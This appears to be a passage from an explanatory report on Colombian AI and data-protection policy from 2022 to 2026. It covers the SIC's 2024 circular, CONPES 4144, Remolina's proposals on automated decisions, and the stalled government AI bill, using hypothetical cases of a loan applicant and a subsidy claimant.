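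Data protection law helps her if the debt record is false. She can demand a correction, under Law 1266 for her credit history and Law 1581 for most other personal data. If the lender refuses to correct the record, she can complain to the SIC, which can order the correction and impose a fine. The lender may also have to prove that it had effective measures to keep its data accurate. Even with correct data, the lender may still refuse the loan. Any fine goes to the state, so she would have to sue to recover her losses.

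If the neighbourhood score is to blame, her file contains nothing to correct. The SIC could ask whether she had authorised the lender to use her address this way, and whether the lender had considered the risks. If she gave valid consent on the application form, her complaint under the data law may be weak, even if the score is unfair. The non-discrimination principle fits her problem much better, but the SIC cannot fine a company for ignoring it.

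The subsidy office is part of the framework's intended audience, so it should list the program in the registry, explain it and watch for discrimination. In his directive, Duque also tells the office to inform citizens about the system and keep a record of its decisions, which would help her find out what went wrong. A city's subsidy office would only be invited to take these steps.

She has the same right to correct a false record at the office as at the lender, and the SIC can order the office to correct it. But the SIC can't fine the office and has to leave any punishment to the Procuraduría. The framework's advice is therefore meant for bodies that the SIC can't fine.

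Unlike the loan applicant, she can challenge the decision itself in the administrative courts, because a refusal of a subsidy is an official decision about her legal position. She can do this even when the neighbourhood score caused the refusal. Either of them could also try a *tutela*, a fast court action for protecting fundamental rights, though it is generally easier to bring one against a public authority than against a private company.

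Suppose the office instead uses a program to divide the housing budget between districts. The program uses only area statistics and does not score her, and her district receives almost nothing. Law 1581 does not apply, because the program uses no personal data. The framework's principles of non-discrimination and inclusion cover the case, but they are not binding. She may not know that there is a decision to challenge, because nobody has rejected an application from her.

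## 2022 to 2026: later policies, attempts at legislation and Remolina's proposals

After Remolina left the SIC in March 2022, ministries wrote more AI policies and Congress considered several AI bills. In 2024 the SIC explained what Law 1581 requires of AI systems. Remolina returned to the university and drafted stronger data protection standards for all of Ibero-America.

### The 2024 roadmap and the SIC's circular

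In early 2024 Minciencias, the science ministry, published a roadmap for adopting AI ethically and sustainably. It covers ethics and governance, education and research, new industries, data, and a group of security topics that includes privacy. Like the 2021 framework, it is soft law. Its importance is mainly political, because Yesenia Olaya, the minister in charge of it, filed the government's AI bill a year later.

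The SIC used its legal powers instead. In Circular 002 of 21 August 2024 it gave instructions to everyone who processes personal data in AI systems. Some of them were new duties, and others repeated the statute:

| Measure | Before the circular | Under the circular |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy impact assessment | Recommended in 2019 and 2021 | Compulsory before design, if a high risk is likely |
| Test of suitability, necessity, reasonableness and proportionality | A method that judges use | Compulsory for personal data in AI |
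| Precaution | No instruction specific to AI | Hold off or take protective measures if serious, irreversible harm is possible but uncertain |
| True, complete and current data | Compulsory under Law 1581 | The same duty, applied to AI |
| Differential privacy | Optional | Still optional |

The impact assessment is the clearest example of advice that became an instruction. A company that skips it when a high risk is likely can be sanctioned under Law 1581, even if nobody has been harmed yet.

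However, the developer is the first to judge whether the risk is high. A lender that considers its scoring program harmless may skip the assessment, and the SIC may learn of the program only when someone complains. The circular also has the same limits as the law behind it, so the SIC still cannot fine a ministry or regulate a program that divides a housing budget using only area statistics.

### CONPES 4144

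The National Council for Economic and Social Policy approved Colombia's second AI policy on 14 February 2025. ESAP's *CONPES 4144* (2026), a presentation from the state school of public administration, lists its six objectives:

1. Ethics and governance.
2. Data and infrastructure.
3. Research, development and innovation.
4. Digital skills.
5. Risk mitigation.
6. Use and adoption of AI.

Ethics now comes first, whereas in 2019 the first principle was to create an AI market. Risk also has its own objective. According to Digital Watch's *Colombia’s national AI policy*, the document builds on CONPES 3975 but says that Colombia still has serious problems with research, infrastructure, governance, talent and access to data.

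The policy's 106 actions run to 2030 at an estimated cost of about 479 billion pesos, or some 115 million US dollars at the time. That is almost four times the 2019 estimate, though over a longer period.

None of this creates a duty that a citizen or the SIC could enforce against a company. CONPES 4144 has the same legal form as its predecessor, so its actions bind only the public bodies that accepted them. The cover lists eight bodies, including the defence, labour and education ministries, but not the SIC. A ministry could still use an action under the ethics objective to prepare a decree or a bill, but any binding duty would come from that decree or the resulting statute.

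The policy runs to 2030, and the government that took office in August 2026 will be in power for most of that period. The policy does not lapse when the President changes, but new ministers can ask the council to replace it.

### Remolina's proposals on automated decisions

Remolina's fullest statement on AI since he left office is a report he wrote for the Ibero-American General Secretariat (SEGIB), which serves 22 countries in Latin America and Europe. *Actualización de los estándares de protección de datos de la Red Iberoamericana* proposes changes to the data protection standards that the region's authorities adopted in 2017. The opinions are his alone, according to a note on the second page. SEGIB posted the report in June 2026, but its comparative tables stop at 31 December 2024. He probably wrote most of it before CONPES 4144 and the government's AI bill existed, which would explain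 why he discusses neither.

He identifies three risks in AI that uses personal data: poor or biased data, faults in the algorithm, and decisions that nobody explains to the people they affect. His four recommendations on AI are to:

1. require data to be true, verifiable and relevant to their purpose, and ban data that could mislead a decision about a human being;
2. oblige organisations to tell people about automated decisions;
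3. create a right to an explanation;
4. ban certain practices, following the European Union's AI regulation of 2024.

The first would change little in Colombia, because Remolina's draft bans partial, incomplete, fragmented or misleading data in almost the same words as article 4 of Law 1581. He is in effect offering a Colombian rule to the other countries. His draft precautionary principle is also very close to the SIC's wording in the 2024 circular. The two texts may have a common source, but the resemblance doesn't show who wrote the wording first.

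The second and third would add much more. Under the draft, an organisation would have to tell people that it uses AI, what information goes into the decision, the basic logic, how the decision could help or harm them, and whether a qualified human checks it. Anyone affected could ask for an explanation of their own case. The explanation would have to be complete, easy to understand and accurate about the system's reasoning. The organisation would also need a responsible person who could hear objections and press for a review.

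This would help the woman whom a lender rejects because of her neighbourhood, since the explanation would at least tell her why she was refused. Winning a case against the lender would be harder. Article 29 of Remolina's draft would ban automated processing that has the effect of discriminating on grounds such as ethnic origin, religion, political opinion or health. Because the ban covers effects, she might win if the score disadvantaged an ethnic group, but probably not if it disadvantaged only poor people, since poverty is not on the list.

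Remolina Angarita's proposed right to an explanation is wider than its European model. As he notes, the European right covers decisions that are based on high-risk systems and have legal effects or affect someone to a similar degree. His version covers any decision "that affects" the person. It has no exception for business secrets, although Guío Español allowed one in 2020, and it doesn't require weighing the benefit of an explanation against the burden of providing it.

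A complete explanation is also much easier to give for some systems than for others. A lender can show an applicant every step of a simple points table. With a large neural network, an explanation short enough to understand may not accurately describe what the system did, and Remolina does not say what the lender should do then. On a strict reading, the lender could not use such a network to decide on loans. Many people would accept that result for loans, but it would be excessive for a program that sorts customers' emails.

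The bans come almost entirely from article 5 of the European regulation. They include:

- manipulation that causes considerable harm;
- social scoring that leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment;
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits;
- building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images;
- inferring emotions at work or school, except for medical or safety reasons.

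The European bans apply to AI systems. Remolina made an important change by applying his to the processing of personal data, so a company could not escape them by arguing that its software is not AI. However, this leaves the same gap as Law 1581. A model that predicts crime by neighbourhood without scoring individuals would fall outside the ban on crime prediction, although it would affect the people who live there.

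On demonstrated accountability, he would require "useful, relevant, effective and timely" mechanisms to prove compliance. His January 2020 slides had a very similar list, so his view of this duty seems to have changed little since his time as a regulator. Under the draft, a company may use self-regulation or certification as part of its proof, but it must still answer to the person concerned and to the authority.

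### What Remolina says about binding force

Remolina's proposals are also soft law for now. The standards are a model for legislators, and he warns that updating them will have no immediate effect by itself. Countries would also have to amend or pass data protection laws, fund capable authorities and carry out practical policies. He found that four of the 22 countries, Bolivia, Guatemala, Honduras and Venezuela, had no general data protection law.

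He makes a similar point about a 2023 judgment of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which recognised people's control over their personal information as a separate human right. He reads the judgment as requiring states to guarantee the right "in practice (not on paper or in theory)".

Much therefore depends on the authorities. Of the 22 countries' rules, 68% give the authority powers to investigate and punish, but only 36% make it independent and 27% require adequate staff and resources. Remolina wants authorities to be free from political and economic pressure and to pay better, so that they don't lose specialists to private companies. He doesn't apply these standards to the SIC in his recommendations. They would be hard for it to meet, because it belongs to the commerce ministry's sector and the President appoints its head.

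He also supports a treaty that he drafted with four other specialists. They argue that it could let the Inter-American Court interpret data protection rights with binding effect, and so force member states to bring their laws into line. The treaty could also create an advisory body to issue non-binding guidance, or soft law, which would operate under the binding text and alongside the Court.

According to figures Remolina collected, the SIC imposed 93 sanctions worth about 4,934 million pesos in 2023 and issued 2,508 orders. It fined the mobile operator Claro 1,306 million pesos, its largest data protection fine up to then, for using people's data without authorisation in a referral scheme. At that year's minimum wage, this was a little over half the legal maximum. The SIC also permanently closed an operation that processed sensitive data, the first time it had used that power. These actions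 came after Remolina's term, and he does not describe any of them as AI cases. He counts sanctions as one measure of whether a law works, but says they must also be proportionate and consistent, and the authority must be able to enforce them.

Besides punishment, he recommends that authorities offer voluntary settlement. His example is SIC Facilita, a free online chat in which a person and a company try to resolve a complaint with the SIC's help. The SIC opened it to data protection cases in February 2019, during his term. By March 2022 it had resolved 76.7% of 9,635 requests, in 20 days on average, compared with about six months for a formal case.

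In later figures, which run to March 2023, 82.9% of users wanted to remove a negative entry from their credit records. A woman with a false debt on file would therefore be a typical user, and she would probably get a faster answer there than from an investigation. But one settlement over the neighbourhood score would leave the score in place for everybody else. The success rate also calls for some caution, because the 2022 figures come from a management report dated Remolina's last day in office and count agreements, in some of which people may have accepted less than the law gave them.

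Remolina's proposals in the SEGIB report are more radical for neurotechnology than for AI. He would allow the use of brain data only for health and related scientific research, and he attaches a model law. For AI, he proposes no model law, only amendments to data protection standards. He had already written about neurotechnology in a 2024 book on "neurorights" (rights against misuse of brain data) and in the Spanish data protection authority's journal. He may think AI rules belong in data protection law, but SEGIB had asked him about data protection, so his proposals do not show that he opposes a separate AI statute.

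No column or interview has turned up in which Remolina comments on CONPES 4144 or the AI bills. In his annex on Colombia, he describes two data bills. One, from 2023, would have replaced Law 1581 with a new 108-article regime, but its sponsors withdrew it in May 2024. The other concerned data sharing between public bodies. He also took part in a panel on a data bill in August 2024, but that alone does not show what he thought of it.

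### The government's AI bill

The science and ICT ministers, Yesenia Olaya and Julián Molina, filed an AI bill on 7 May 2025. In the announcement, Gobierno de Colombia's *Para regular y desarrollar la tecnología en el país, Gobierno nacional radicó* (2025), Olaya argued that AI needs rules that protect human dignity as well as promote economic development. MinTIC's *Proyecto de Ley Inteligencia Artificial en Colombia* (2025), the ICT ministry's summary, lists aims that include protecting people's rights, preventing job losses, and reducing discrimination and the manipulation of information.

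The bill follows the European Union in sorting AI systems by risk. The European regulation bans some practices, sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems and imposes transparency duties on certain others. Such a law could cover more than Law 1581 does, because a system can be dangerous without using personal data.

The ministers' bill has progressed slowly. It seems to have begun as Senate bill 442 of 2025, which has the same title in Gaceta del Congreso's *Informe de ponencia para primer debate al Proyecto de Ley número 442* (2025). Congress shelved it before the next legislative year began. It returned as bill 043 in the Senate and 324 in the House, and in Gaceta del Congreso's *Informe de Ponencia Positiva para primer debate al Proyecto de Ley* (2025), dated 4 December, the legislators in charge of it recommended it to the Sixth Committees of both chambers. By then its title referred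 to "competitive and innovative" AI as well as ethical and responsible AI, perhaps to reassure companies.

On 26 March 2026 the Mesa de Trabajo Multiactor sobre Regulación de Inteligencia Artificial, a group that brings together different sectors, was still sending the committees its comments, in *Intervención ciudadana colectiva de la Mesa de Trabajo Multiactor* (2026). Under Article 162 of the Constitution, a bill carries over to a new legislative year only if it has passed its first debate in one of the chambers, and the year ended on 20 June. If the committees had not approved the bill by then, it lapsed and someone would have to file it again. There is no sign that they approved it, or that it had become law by December 2026.

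In July 2026 the political party Centro Democrático published a bill on AI at work, *Armonización de la inteligencia artificial para el trabajo* (2026). The bill lists CONPES 3975, which is not a law, under "legal foundations", next to the Labour Code. This fits Medina González's point about the practical weight of CONPES documents.

### How broad an AI law should be

In a commentary for FEDe. Colombia, Beatriz Botero Arcila called two earlier AI bills, 059 and 200 of 2023, over-inclusive. Her objection applies to the government's bill only as far as that bill is equally broad.

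Botero Arcila's objection does apply to part of Remolina's proposal. A two-person company that recommends films would owe its users explanations on the same terms as a bank that refuses mortgages. To lower the cost of compliance, Remolina suggests that authorities give small businesses templates, checklists, worked examples and a telephone line. These would help, but a risk threshold like the one in the SIC's circular would address the objection more directly.

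In *Hacia una regulación ética y sostenible*, Vargas concludes that the May 2025 bill would need careful implementation, adequate funding, political will and public participation for an adapted foreign model to benefit all of Colombian society. Remolina makes a similar point in his remarks on standards without funded authorities.

A middle course would be a short framework law that sets binding principles, with sandboxes to test new uses, regular reviews by Congress and a national system of independent technical audits. The case for it is that a detailed statute would soon be out of date, while principles last longer and regulators can revise the rest. Like Remolina's approach, it would require organisations to produce evidence. But his four recommendations on AI include neither sandboxes nor independent audits, even though his office had launched a sandbox in 2021.

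The audits would fill a gap in his proposal, because his right to an explanation starts with a request from someone who knows that a system has made a decision about them. An auditor could compare a lender's approvals across neighbourhoods and find the pattern before any applicant complained. An auditor could also examine the program that divides the housing budget, which doesn't make decisions about individuals.
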